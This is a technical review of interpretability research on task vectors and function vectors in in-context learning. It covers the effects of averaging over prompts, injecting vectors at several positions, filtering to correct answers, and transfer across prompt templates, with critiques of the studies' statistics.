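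This rules out most tasks that work in both directions. Suppose a task must turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. Both are outputs of the same rank-one matrix, so they lie on the same line, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$. The matrix multiplies everything on that line by $c$. Applying it twice must return $x$, so $x = c^2x$ and $c$ is 1 or −1. The task can therefore only copy the input or reverse its sign.

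The paper tests the prediction in Llama-7B by mixing each task with its inverse. A prompt might contain both "a → A" and "B → b", so the model has to switch the case of every letter.

| Task and its inverse | Vector, forward only | Vector, inverse only | Few-shot, mixed | Vector, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
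| English and Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Letter case is the clearest result, because the model switches case perfectly with real demonstrations. With the vector, it gives the right letter but gets the case right only about half the time. The results for translation are harder to interpret, since mixing its directions also hurts ordinary few-shot prompting. The vector still works for copying and antonyms, which the paper matches to the two exceptions in the proof, treating an antonym as a reversal of sign.

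However, the algebra can't describe a language model literally, because one vector works well for capitals. Under the algebra, capitals would be ruled out too, since Paris and Tokyo would have to lie along the same direction. A pretrained model has already learned the capitals, so a demonstration only has to indicate which knowledge to use.

A single demonstration can leave the task ambiguous, which explains the results without the algebra. "a → A" fits both "write in upper case" and "switch the case", and a model that sees only this pair will probably apply the first rule. "Happy → sad" doesn't have this ambiguity because giving the opposite works in both directions. Copying does too. String length is ambiguous because no single labeled string can show where the label changes.

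A task vector often works better than an ordinary demonstration, though. In the same paper's tests, Llama-13B scored 85% on linguistic tasks and 74% on translation with a task vector and no demonstrations, compared with 56% and 58% with one real demonstration. Scores on knowledge tasks were about equal. The 2026 conference abstract of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes task vectors as "representative demonstrations", which fits these results better than describing them as typical demonstrations would.

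### Injecting at every arrow

If each vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should convey more than a single vector does. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tests this by replacing the state at every arrow in a few-shot prompt, not just the last one. A prompt with four demonstrations has five arrows, and each receives a vector from a different prompt.

| Llama-13B, four demonstrations | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at every arrow |
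|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tasks | 81.5% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Two-way tasks | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| Linguistic tasks | 88.9% | 92.8% | 92.4% |

The extra vectors add about one point on average and two on the two-way tasks, where the theory predicts the most benefit. But accuracy is slightly lower on linguistic tasks with four demonstrations and on translation tasks with one, two or three. The method uses five source prompts of ten demonstrations each, while the single vector needs only one. Injecting the average of all five vectors at the last arrow would show whether the gain comes from the extra positions or the extra demonstrations.

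Injecting at more positions can also lower accuracy. When Yang and colleagues injected extracted hidden states at the last five tokens of a zero-shot prompt instead of only the last, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 37.8% to 19.2%. In a short prompt, those five tokens include some or all of the query, so the method overwrites part of the query, such as "Egypt", with hidden states from a different one, such as "Peru". Accuracy with function vectors, which they added at each position, fell from 37.3% to 6.1%.

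The trained vectors performed about equally well at five positions (82.4%) and at one (83.5%). Training a single vector to switch the case of letters would test whether the limit on two-way tasks comes from using one position or from building the vector out of demonstrations.

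## How many demonstrations and prompts should be combined?

A researcher who wants a vector to reflect more demonstrations can include more of them in each prompt (a larger $k$), average the vectors from several prompts (a larger $N$), or average over several tokens in one prompt. These methods can give different results because the model can weight some demonstrations in a prompt more heavily than others, while averaging weights every vector equally.

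### More demonstrations in one prompt

Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations $k$ from 0 to 32 in Gemma 3. In 12 of their 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations restored the task better in a zero-shot prompt. The exceptions were the two counting tasks, where more demonstrations improved the model's performance a lot without a matching improvement in the vector's effect.

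Few-shot accuracy rises with $k$ too, and the ratio between the vector's accuracy and few-shot accuracy stays fairly stable. For example, if few-shot accuracy rises from 50% with one demonstration to 90% with eight, while the vector's accuracy rises from 40% to 72%, the vector gains 32 points but recovers 80% of few-shot accuracy in both cases. A longer prompt therefore seems to give a better vector because the model has identified the task more reliably, while the share of accuracy lost in extraction stays about the same. Reporting only the vector's accuracy would make it look as if extraction had improved.

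If the ratio is stable, the vector should stop improving at about the same $k$ as the model. For easy tasks, this happens at a small $k$. Zheng and colleagues found that on the capitals task, vectors from three or more demonstrations did about as well as real demonstrations.

In Qwen3, four tasks stayed below half of few-shot accuracy at $k = 32$ in every model size. Two were again the counting tasks, and the others were English-to-French translation and choosing the first of five words. The need to track intermediate results may explain the counting failures, but choosing the first word requires hardly any tracking, so that failure must have another cause.

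Li and colleagues also measured how much the vectors for a task vary from prompt to prompt. In Gemma 3, the variance generally fell as the number of demonstrations $k$ rose, which they took as a sign that the representation converges with more evidence. In some Qwen3 models the variance tended to rise, but longer prompts gave better vectors there too, so a task's vectors can improve without converging in this sense.

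The length of the vectors also tended to fall with $k$ in Gemma 3 and to rise in some Qwen3 models, which complicates this result because variance depends on length. If every vector shrinks by 10%, the variance falls by 19%, even though the directions are as scattered as before. Dividing the variance by the squared length would show whether the Gemma 3 vectors become more alike or just shorter.

### What each demonstration contributes

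Wang, Wang and colleagues (*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, 2026) split a function vector into contributions from individual demonstrations. They computed a separate function vector for each prompt, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and prompts of three, five or ten demonstrations, and repeated the analysis on five other Gemma and Llama models.

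To isolate demonstration $i$, they blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to that demonstration and the query. The selected attention heads then produced a partial vector $v_i$. They tested whether a weighted sum of the partial vectors reproduces the full one:

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i v_i$$

Wang and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so their weighted sum fits well only if a demonstration's share depends mostly on its position in the prompt. The structure of attention doesn't guarantee this. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, but the head computes new weights for each prompt, and hiding one demonstration changes the attention that the others receive.

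The sum fit the real vector well. With three or five demonstrations in Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.925 for every task, and the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance. When injected, the sum recovered at least 97% of the real vector's accuracy, according to the slides Wang and colleagues presented with the paper.

The sum matched the real vector less closely in a small test with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models. With attention between demonstrations intact, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.85–0.92, and the sum's accuracy was 82% to 112% of the real vector's.

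However, much of the fit does not depend on the particular demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce each vector from the partial vectors of a different prompt for the same task, the cosine was still often 0.80–0.85, so most of a function vector is common to all prompts for a task. The remaining gap shows that something specific to the prompt also matters. This may not be only the demonstrations, because each partial vector includes attention to the query, and swapping prompts changes the query too.

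### When demonstrations are ambiguous

The weights show how a model can combine demonstrations better than a plain average would. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which most demonstrations fit two tasks. In a past-tense prompt, for example, "let → let" fits both forming the past tense and copying the word, while "make → made" fits only the past tense. They compared the intact model with one in which no demonstration could attend to another. In the ambiguous rows below, only the second and fourth demonstrations identify the task.

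| Task, five demonstrations | Weights, demonstrations isolated | Weights, intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.16, 0.20, 0.21, 0.25, 0.31 | 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19, 0.18 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50, −0.01 |
| Capitalization, ambiguous | 0.14, 0.30, 0.18, 0.31, 0.22 | 0.18, 0.51, 0.00, 0.48, −0.09 |

With isolated demonstrations, the weights on the capitals task increase towards the end of the prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* similarly reports that late demonstrations matter more in an ordinary language model, measured by how much the vector changes when one demonstration is changed. In the intact Gemma model, this pattern disappears on the capitals task. On the ambiguous tasks, the two informative demonstrations dominate, and the last demonstration makes almost no contribution or a slightly negative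 one.

Attention changes in the same way. In a past-tense prompt with ten demonstrations, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the selected heads' attention when the demonstrations were isolated and 61% in the intact model.

Reading earlier demonstrations could improve the vector by changing which demonstrations the heads attend to, or by changing what they copy from each one. Wang and colleagues switched these effects on and off separately in 180 ambiguous settings, which differed in model, task, prompt length and order. The change in attention added at least five points of accuracy in 146 of them, and the change in content did so in 56. In 48 of 90 settings with ordinary tasks, neither change added as much as five points.

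Whether ten demonstrations share a prompt or come from ten separate prompts may matter little for a task like capitals, but it should matter a lot for an ambiguous task. A prompt containing only "let → let" does not distinguish the past tense from copying, and averaging it with similar prompts does not add the missing information. If the same prompt also contains "make → made", the model can give more weight to that informative pair. Increasing $N$ therefore does not make up for a $k$ too small to identify the task.

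### What averaging over prompts can remove

A simple model shows how much averaging can help. Suppose the vector from prompt $i$ is

$$v_i = m + e_i$$

where $m$ is the part common to all prompts for the task and $e_i$ is noise from the particular demonstrations and query. The noise is independent between prompts, averages to zero and is typically $s$ times as long as $m$. Averaging $N$ vectors leaves $m$ unchanged and shrinks the squared length of the noise by a factor of $N$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the remaining noise is almost perpendicular to $m$, so the average $\bar v$ has an expected cosine of about

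$$\cos(\bar v, m) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/N}}$$

| Noise-to-signal ratio | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| s = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When there is a lot of noise, the vector from a single prompt points mostly in the wrong direction, and averaging over 16 prompts corrects most of the error. One prompt is nearly enough when there is little noise. Going from 16 to 100 prompts adds little in either case.

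A researcher can estimate $s$ without injecting anything, by measuring the cosine between vectors from two different prompts. Under the same assumptions, this cosine is about $1/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.2 for $s = 2$ and 0.8 for $s = 0.5$. Wang and colleagues found cosines of 0.80–0.85 after swapping prompts, which suggest an $s$ of roughly 0.4 to 0.75 for function vectors in their models, depending on how noisy the reconstruction itself is. The vector from a single prompt would then have a cosine of 0.8 or more with the common part.

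We can't tell how large $s$ is from the clusters that Hendel and colleagues found among single-prompt vectors. In the model above, the expected squared distance between two vectors for the same task is $2s^2|m|^2$. If another task has common part $m'$ and noise of similar size, the expected squared distance between a vector from each task is larger by $|m - m'|^2$. Vectors for the same task will therefore be closer on average however large the noise is, as long as $m$ and $m'$ differ.

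### What averaging leaves in

Averaging keeps everything the prompts have in common, not just the task. If every prompt uses the same template, has the same number of demonstrations and ends with a country, the average retains the effects of all three. We can write the common part as $m = t + b$, where $t$ encodes the task and $b$ everything else. If $t$ and $b$ are equally long and perpendicular, the cosine between the average and $t$ cannot exceed 0.71, however many prompts are averaged. Using many prompts therefore does not guarantee a useful vector, as the weak zero-shot results of Todd and colleagues' layer average illustrate.

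Removing $b$ requires varying or subtracting it. Nadaf's recipe subtracts the average of zero-shot prompts in the same template, which should cancel much of the template's effect, but it cannot cancel effects that appear only with demonstrations, such as the model's tendency to give another one-word answer.

In the theory of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, averaging also cannot remove the limit on two-way tasks, because the average of 100 task vectors still contains only one blended input and one blended output. It therefore still acts like a single demonstration.

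### Averaged and single vectors compared

Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on the same tasks. In the table, "single" is the accuracy with a vector from one prompt, and "average" is the accuracy with the mean vector over many prompts (the paper does not specify how many). All these vectors come from the last token before the answer.

| Task | LLaMA 7B: single | Average | Llama 3 8B: single | Average | Qwen 2.5 7B: single | Average |
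|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Capital | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Language | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Profession | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Religion | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Simple string | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Complex string | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
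| Digit is 5 or more | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| y ≥ x, 8 demonstrations | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| y ≥ x, 16 demonstrations | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Across the five knowledge tasks, averaging adds a mean of 14 points in LLaMA 7B, with gains of 22 on religion and 21 on profession. The mean gain is 15 points in Pythia 6.9B and 25 in Vicuna 7B. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the changes range from −1 to +3 points. The noise model explains this pattern if single vectors are noisy in the three older models and already close to the common direction in the two newer ones. The failure of a single vector in an older model is thus weak evidence that the model has no vector for the task.

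Noise explains the categorization results less well. In LLaMA 7B, averaging helps on simple strings but lowers accuracy by four to six points on three of the other four rows. Noise alone could not cause this loss, because averaging would only bring the vector closer to $m$. The averaged vector may make the model give the same label every time. That would score about 50% on a balanced task, which is consistent with the scores of 0.49.

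The gain on simple strings is also ambiguous, because outputs other than 0 and 1 count as errors. An average that only made the model answer 0 or 1 would raise accuracy even if it contained no information about where the label changes.

Averaging also changes the comparison with real demonstrations. On capitals in LLaMA 7B, the averaged vector scores 0.92 and the few-shot prompt scores 0.86. But the vector has the benefit of far more data, since it combines four demonstrations from every prompt in the average, while the few-shot prompt has only four in total.

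As Zheng and colleagues point out, a model answering a real prompt has only the hidden states from that prompt, so a vector from a single prompt is better evidence of how in-context learning works. A vector averaged over many prompts shows what different prompts for a task have in common, and is the better choice for steering a model.

### When the variation is not noise

Averaging has a different effect on local vectors, which come from the demonstrations' answer tokens. Zheng and colleagues averaged these over prompts too, separately for each position in the prompt. On all five categorization rows, accuracy fell by five to six points in Llama 3 8B and five to seven in Qwen 2.5 7B. On knowledge tasks, it changed by at most two points in either model.

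The difference makes sense if local vectors contain the evidence from their own demonstrations. The vector at the third answer token might reflect that a string of six letters has the label 1. Averaging that vector over prompts would mix strings of many lengths and both labels, removing much of the information the model needs to find the boundary. In this case, the $e_i$ term in the noise model would be part of the signal. Losing the details of individual demonstrations is harmless for capitals, because any country and its capital indicate the same task.

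### Averaging over positions in one prompt

Zheng and colleagues also averaged the local vectors of a single prompt with each other, so that one vector represented all its demonstrations.

| Task | LLaMA 7B: separate | Averaged over positions | Llama 3 8B: separate | Averaged over positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five knowledge tasks | 0.48–0.81 | 0.00 | 0.58–0.88 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Simple string | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
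| Complex string | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Digit is 5 or more | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| y ≥ x, 8 demonstrations | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| y ≥ x, 16 demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

They conclude that the information in different local vectors cannot simply be averaged. This is clearly true on the knowledge tasks, where averaging reduces accuracy to zero. A likely reason is that the hidden state at "Tokyo" encodes the word as well as the task. Averaging the states at "Beijing", "Tokyo" and "Ottawa" produces a state that matches no city, and this same unfamiliar state then appears after every country in the prompt.

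Categorization seems to survive averaging better, but this may be only because it has two labels. A model that gives the same answer to every query gets almost every capital wrong and about half of the strings right. Most of the averaged categorization scores are close to or below one half. Only the scores for simple strings in LLaMA 7B (0.66) and Vicuna 7B (0.70) clearly suggest that the rule survives. In Pythia 6.9B, all the categorization scores are zero too.

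Averaging over positions can also work with the separators between inputs and outputs, such as arrows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*. Their vector consists of the attention outputs at a separator in each of the early layers, and it replaces the corresponding outputs in the new run. They report average zero-shot improvements across six datasets of 10.2% in Llama 2 7B and 5.9% in GPT-J, along with less variation between prompts. In few-shot prompts, the improvements were only 1.2% and 1.7%.

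Arrows are better suited to averaging than answer tokens because each arrow comes just before an answer, so its state has to indicate what kind of answer comes next. In "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", the second arrow effectively ends a one-demonstration prompt with Japan as the query, and the last arrow ends a two-demonstration prompt with Peru as the query. Averaging over arrows therefore resembles averaging over prompts, but it needs only one run of the model.

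The resemblance has limits. The prompts are nested, so an unusual first demonstration affects every later arrow and the noise is not independent. The prompts also differ in length. With ten demonstrations, Li, Liu and colleagues leave out the first arrow and average over the next ten, which follow one to ten complete pairs, or 5.5 on average. The early arrows should give weaker vectors, so the improvement suggests that canceling the effects of individual queries outweighs that weakness. The cancellation is incomplete, and the researchers attribute results below ordinary few-shot prompting on some datasets to the remaining traces of other queries.

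### Averaging only over correct answers

Todd and colleagues average only over prompts that the model answers correctly, because they want to study in-context learning when it succeeds. This filter can remove an error that averaging over more prompts cannot. Suppose the model copies the verb instead of changing it in a quarter of past-tense prompts. Those prompts would make up about a quarter of the average whether it included 20 prompts or 2,000, but the filter would exclude them.

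But a model can identify the task as translation and still answer wrongly because it can't produce the French word. In Hendel and colleagues' experiments, GPT-J translated only about 54% of words correctly with real demonstrations, so the filter would discard nearly half of such prompts, including many whose hidden states might encode the task well. Comparing a vector extracted from the failed prompts with one from the successful prompts would help distinguish these failures from those where the model misidentified the task. If both vectors worked equally well, the model must have identified the task in the failed prompts too.

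The filter also narrows what a function vector can show. The vector supports the claim that successful runs share a direction that induces the task, but it does not show that the direction is present whenever a model reads demonstrations or that its absence causes failures. When selecting attention heads, Todd and colleagues similarly use only tasks on which the model does better with ten demonstrations than it would by always giving the most common answer.

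A related filter removes test queries that the model gets wrong with real demonstrations. Without this filter, GPT-J's accuracy fell only slightly, on a few tasks, which shows that the vector's effect is not confined to easy queries. The vector still came from prompts that the model answered correctly.

The filter can also bias a vector towards some answers. If a model recognizes positive film reviews more reliably than negative ones, more of the positive prompts pass. Because the prompts end in real queries, the hidden states may already favor the answer, and the average would then favor "positive" even if the original prompts were evenly split. Keeping equal numbers of correct prompts for each label would prevent this. The capitals task doesn't need this correction, because nearly every query has a different answer.

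## Does a vector extracted with one template work in another?

The prompts used to extract a vector usually share a template, so averaging over more of them doesn't remove the template's effects. If the vector depended on those effects, it would stop working in a prompt with a different template. In a test of *cross-template transfer*, researchers extract a vector with one template, inject it into a zero-shot prompt that uses another, and count the correct answers. This test doesn't show whether the two templates yield similar vectors, since quite different vectors could both make the model name capitals.

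### One source template and twenty new ones

Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from GPT-J with "Q:" and "A:" prompts and added them at layer 9 to prompts in 20 other templates. The templates differed in the words and punctuation around the inputs and outputs.

| GPT-J, average over six tasks | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector | Shuffled outputs, no vector | Shuffled outputs, with vector |
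|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 5.5 ± 0.8% | 57.5 ± 1.7% | 39.1 ± 1.2% | 90.8 ± 0.9% |
| 20 other templates | 6.2 ± 4.3% | 40.0 ± 16.7% | 32.3 ± 12.8% | 76.2 ± 13.8% |

On zero-shot prompts, the vector adds 52 points in the original template and 34 in the others, so it keeps about 65% of its effect. On prompts with shuffled outputs it keeps 85%, and part of that drop occurs even without a vector, when GPT-J also loses seven points. Shuffled demonstrations probably help because they show the new template in use, including what kind of text follows the separator. A zero-shot prompt contains the separator only once, with nothing after it.

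Todd and colleagues call function vectors robust to input forms and describe the results as similar to those for the original template, despite the higher variance. "Robust" fairly describes the average effect, which is still large (40% against 6%), but it is too strong a claim about any particular template. The spread grows from 1.7 points, which is variation between random seeds, to 16.7. If the larger figure mainly reflects differences between templates, and scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one template in six scores below 23%.

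GPT-J may do poorly on some of those templates even with real demonstrations. Dividing the vector's accuracy by few-shot accuracy in the same template would show whether low accuracy comes from poor transfer or from the template itself.

Later papers repeat the favorable summary without reporting the spread in results. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes function vectors as robust across prompt variations, and also calls the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues function vectors. But the 20-template test covered only sums of attention head outputs, so it provides no evidence about whether replacing a whole hidden state works across templates.

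### Ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues also tried the antonym vector in sentences that don't resemble a list of worked examples. They added it at the last token of the sentence and at every token GPT-J generated. They counted an answer as correct if the antonym appeared within five tokens.

| Sentence, with the query word in place of x | No vector | With antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
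| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A longer passage about finding x in a book and looking it up, ending in "it turns out that it means" | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last sentence is the most informative because it calls for a synonym, yet GPT-J still gives the antonym more than half the time. The vector must therefore specify the task. Its results also have the largest spread, 11 points compared with 2 to 5 for the other sentences.

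Todd and colleagues consider these results on par with their zero-shot results, where the antonym vector scored 48.2%, and report the same for all six tasks. However, the sentence test is easier to pass, because GPT-J has five tokens in which to produce the antonym and receives the vector at each step, whereas the zero-shot test counts only the first token of the answer. The sentence results show that the vector works outside its template, but not that it works equally well there.

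The vector sometimes does more than the task requires. After "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for", the English-to-French vector makes GPT-J write "lien" and then repeat the rest of the sentence in French. A vector extracted from one-word translations therefore also makes the model switch to French in general. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) likewise finds that function vectors retain some information about the prompt format they were extracted from.

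In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) repeated the natural-text test with Llama 2-Chat 7B on antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalization. Accuracy stayed well above the baseline on all four tasks, but it was generally lower than with prompts that resembled the source, even though the researchers accepted the right answer anywhere in the generated text. They ran the same test with *in-context vectors*, which they derived from differences between activations on contrasting examples and added at every layer. These vectors lost nearly all their effect on some tasks and kept it on others, so a vector's sensitivity to wording also depends on how researchers build it.

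### Eight templates tested against each other

Both of these studies mainly vary the prompt that receives the vector. Nadaf also varied the source, using 12 tasks, six models and eight templates per task. There are two templates in each of four styles: natural ("The opposite of {X} is"), symbolic ("antonym({X}) ="), question ("What is the antonym of {X}?") and formal ("Antonym relation: {X} maps to"). Each vector is the mean few-shot state minus the mean zero-shot state in the same template. Testing each template's vector in the other seven gives 56 directed pairs per task, 672 per model and 4,032 in total.

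The table shows results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The last column compares the vector's gain over the zero-shot baseline in other templates with its gain in the template it was extracted with. This comparison assumes that the baseline averages over the same eight templates.

| Task | No vector | Few-shot | Vector, same template | Vector, other templates | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
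| Plural | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 111% |
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 102% |
| Object's color | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 102% |
| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 94% |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.357 | 0.340 | 91% |
| Capitalization | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.413 | 0.348 | 81% |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.892 | 0.793 | 75% |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.357 | 0.316 | 74% |
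| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.833 | 0.656 | 35% |

Accuracy on the other three tasks (naming a word's category, reversing a word and flipping the sentiment of a sentence) was below 10% even with the source template, so they can't show whether a vector transfers. On the tasks above this 10% threshold, changing the template lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.9 to 5.8 points, depending on the model.

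For translation, accuracy alone overstates how well the vector transfers. Llama scores 0.656 with the vector in a new template, but it scores 0.56 without any vector. The vector therefore adds about 10 points in a new template, compared with 27 in the template it was extracted with.

The antonym vectors also transfer between different readout tokens with no loss in average accuracy. The eight antonym templates end in "is", "of", "=", an arrow, a question mark or "to", and only 4 of the 56 directed template pairs share a final token. Subtracting the zero-shot mean probably helps the vectors transfer between tokens.

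Nadaf found no effect of template style on transfer. In the base Llama, transfer averaged 41.7% between templates of the same style and 42.8% between templates of different styles. The other five models showed no significant difference either. Judging by the reported t-statistic, the test could have missed an advantage of about four percentage points for matching styles, but not a large one.

Individual templates differ a lot, even within a style. Over the nine tasks in the table, vectors tested in their own template average 41% for one symbolic template, the function call ("antonym({X}) ="), and 68% for another, the arrow ("opposite: {X} →"). Comparing styles can't detect such differences, because it tests only whether vectors from one template work in similar-looking ones.

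### Are weak source vectors to blame?

Nadaf attributes failed transfers mainly to the source template, arguing that some templates produce weak vectors that fail in every template. The evidence is a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93 between a vector's accuracy in its own template and its accuracy in others.

However, each of these correlations pools all the tasks. Plurals are easy and synonyms are hard in every template, which would produce a high correlation even if the source template made no difference within a task. The nine pairs of task averages in the table already correlate at about 0.96. Nadaf raises the same problem with vector similarity, whose apparent relationship with transfer disappears once the tasks are separated. Computing the correlation within each task would show how much the source template matters.

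Weak sources also can't explain why accuracy falls when the template changes. Each of the eight vectors counts equally in both the same-template and cross-template averages. If each vector had the same accuracy in every template, the two averages would match.

Nadaf suggests that a few weak source templates cause the 17.6-point drop in English-to-Spanish translation. The vectors from the two weakest templates score 0.56 and 0.72 in their own templates. Even if both had failed on every query in every other template, the average would have fallen by only 16 points, so at least some of the stronger vectors must also lose accuracy.

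Plurals show the opposite pattern, with the average score rising from 0.845 in the same template to 0.887 across templates. Six of the eight templates already score 100% with their own vectors, so the rise must come from the other two, "{X} in plural form is" (0.16) and "plural({X}) =" (0.60). At least one of them must yield a vector that works better in other templates than in its own. A low same-template score can therefore mean that the template is a poor place to inject a vector, even if the vector is good.

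One feature of the receiving prompt may be word order. In four tasks, the lowest score by far belongs to the only template that begins with the query:

| Task | Template that begins with the query | Its accuracy | Best other template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | {X} has the opposite meaning of | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Country to capital | {X}'s capital city is | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Plural | {X} in plural form is | 0.16 | 1.00 |
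| Capitalization | {X} in uppercase is | 0.00 | 0.90 |

In "The capital of Egypt is", the token "Egypt" can attend to "capital", so the model can start retrieving Cairo at that token. In "Egypt's capital city is", "capital" comes after "Egypt", so this isn't possible. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hendel and colleagues' vectors work well in "Egypt →", which also begins with the query. The template "{X} starts with the letter" begins with the query too, and it is only slightly below average for its task.

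### The prompt already names the task

The larger problem with Nadaf's results is that every template names its task. Without a vector, the base Llama already reaches 56% accuracy on "The Spanish word for {X} is" and its variants. A vector could therefore pass Nadaf's transfer test without specifying the task, by making the model respond to the instruction already in the prompt.

The apparent counterexample is capitals, where a vector from another template raises accuracy from 8% to 63%, perhaps just by encouraging a one-word answer. The prompt asks for the capital explicitly, and an 8-billion-parameter model surely knows more than 8% of them. The baseline is more likely low because the model continues with something other than a direct answer, such as "a city of", and uses up its five tokens. A signal to answer in one word would be much the same in every template, which would also explain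 the lack of a style effect.

Baseline and steered accuracy correlate at 0.73 to 0.87 across the six models, which fits this account. Prompts that already work fairly well without a vector tend to work best with one, and Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities.

How much task information the vectors contain depends partly on what Nadaf subtracted. In one version of the paper, the subtracted prompts contain incorrect demonstrations rather than none. Incorrect demonstrations also show short answers, so subtracting them should remove a general tendency to answer briefly and leave more of the task information.

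An earlier pilot study by Nadaf, in a post that LessWrong rejected, included templates that don't name the task, such as "hot ↔ cold". In the same base model, same-template accuracy was lower in the pilot than in the later study (57% versus 74% for antonyms, and 0% versus 41% for capitalization). This may be because naming the task helps, but other templates also changed between the studies.

A better test would use prompts that name the wrong task. If the antonym vector made the model answer "The Spanish word for hot is" with "cold", the vector must be specifying the task. Todd and colleagues' synonym sentence is such a test, and the function vector works on it about half the time. The prompts in their 20-template test also reveal little about the task, with a baseline of 6%. The two studies use different methods and models, but the hints in Nadaf's templates may be one reason why Nadaf's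 vectors lose so much less when the template changes.

### When the form of the answer changes

Cheng and Zhang changed the output format instead of the wording around it. They again replaced the states of all the output tokens at once, this time with states from a prompt for a variant of the same task.

| States from | Prompt demonstrates | Source format produced |
|---|---|---|
| Upper case ("WORD") | Upper case with a period ("WORD.") | 0% |
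| Word length as a digit ("5") | Word length as a word ("five") | 0% |
| Repeated word ("word word") | Repeated word with a comma ("word, word") | 90% |

Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores templates for its output rather than an abstract task. The zeros don't establish this, because both prompts in a pair demonstrate the same operation. A model unaffected by the intervention would still put the word in upper case and add a period, and their scoring would count this as a failed transfer. The zeros therefore show that the inserted states did not override the demonstrated format, but leave open whether the operation transfers. The result also doesn't apply directly to task vectors, because these go into prompts that don't demonstrate a competing format.

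### Does the best layer move with the template?

Todd and colleagues used layer 9 for all 20 templates. If other layers work better for some templates, the fixed layer explains some of the drop from 57.5% to 40.0%. The loss is probably small if a template's best layer is only one or two away from layer 9, since function vectors work across a broad range of early and middle layers.

Nadaf searched for the best layer and strength (α), which favors high scores in both conditions. In the same-template test, Nadaf searched separately for each template. For the cross-template test, the paper says only that accuracy is the mean over the 56 pairs "at the best layer and α", which could mean one setting for all the pairs or a separate setting for each.

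Nadaf reports about 98,000 steering configurations per model. Twelve tasks with 64 combinations of source and receiving template, 16 layers and 8 strengths make 98,304, so the study apparently tested every pair at every setting and could have chosen the layer and strength separately for each pair. If Nadaf instead used one setting for all pairs, the cross-template scores understate how well the vectors transfer. If each pair had its own setting, the same-template and cross-template scores are comparable, but they are too optimistic for someone who has to apply a vector to an unfamiliar prompt and can't tune it first. That person needs to know the accuracy when the layer and strength are chosen on the source template.

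The only published layer data for a single template come from the capitals task in the base Llama. The arrow template works best at layer 4, while the mean best layer over all eight templates is 6.5, so the other seven average 6.9. The difference of about three layers suggests that the best layer depends on the template, but it could also come from the failed template "{X}'s capital city is", whose best layer is close to arbitrary. If that layer were 20, the remaining six would average 4.7, close to the arrow template. Nadaf's existing runs should contain the accuracy of every template at each tested layer, so checking whether the best layer changes with the template would take no new experiments.

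## Is it the same vector when the task is presented in another format?

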